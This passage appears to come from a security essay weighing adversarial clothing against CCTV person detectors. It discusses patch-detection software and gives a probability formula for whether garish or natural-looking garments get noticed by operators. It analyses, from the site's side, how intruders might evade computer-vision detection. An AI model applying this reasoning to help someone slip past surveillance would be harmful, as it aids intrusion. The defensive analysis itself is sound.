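Software that learns only what is normal would suit such a site. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a tool that learns from clean pictures and needs no examples of attacks. It targets faint changes to digital pictures rather than clothing, but a similar tool would have a much narrower range of normal to learn if people wore plain overalls instead of street clothes.

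Software that checks clothing often begins by finding the people, and if it uses the same person detector, it will never check the clothes of someone the detector misses. It should search the whole picture instead, or any region that moves. Reflective strips on workwear have strong contrast and might cause false alerts, so the site should test its own workwear first.

Issued clothing is also impractical in many offices and car parks. Visitors could wear a plain coat over their clothes, but staff who arrive by car will be wearing what they put on at home.

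### What this does to the self-defeat argument

Patch-finding software strengthens the claim that garish garments defeat themselves, because the pattern can attract attention even when nobody happens to be looking. To add it to the earlier formula, let *q* be the chance that the software flags the garment and *a* the chance that the operator then acts:

P = 1 − *m*(1 − *v* · *s*)(1 − *q* · *a*)

With the earlier figures and a 20 percent chance of unprompted viewing, the garish garment had a 22 percent chance of being noticed and the natural-looking one had a 28 percent chance. If the software flags 90 percent of garish garments and the operator acts on 90 percent of those alerts, the garish garment's chance of being noticed rises to 85 percent. If both rates are 50 percent for natural-looking garments, the natural-looking garment's chance rises to 46 percent. With no unprompted viewing, the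 chances would still be 82 and 44 percent.

The garish garment is now the easier of the two to notice, but wearing it isn't necessarily worse for the intruder than wearing plain clothes, in which the site would notice him 90 percent of the time. It would be worse only if at least 88 percent of its appearances led to an alert that the operator acted on.

The benefit disappears if the software doesn't recognise the pattern, as happened with NAPGuard and the 2025 outfit. It also shrinks if false alerts teach operators to ignore the software. If they acted on only 30 percent of alerts about garish garments, the site's chance of noticing one would fall from 85 to 43 percent. Before relying on the software, a site could run it for a few ordinary weeks and count how many alerts it raises and how many the operators follow up.
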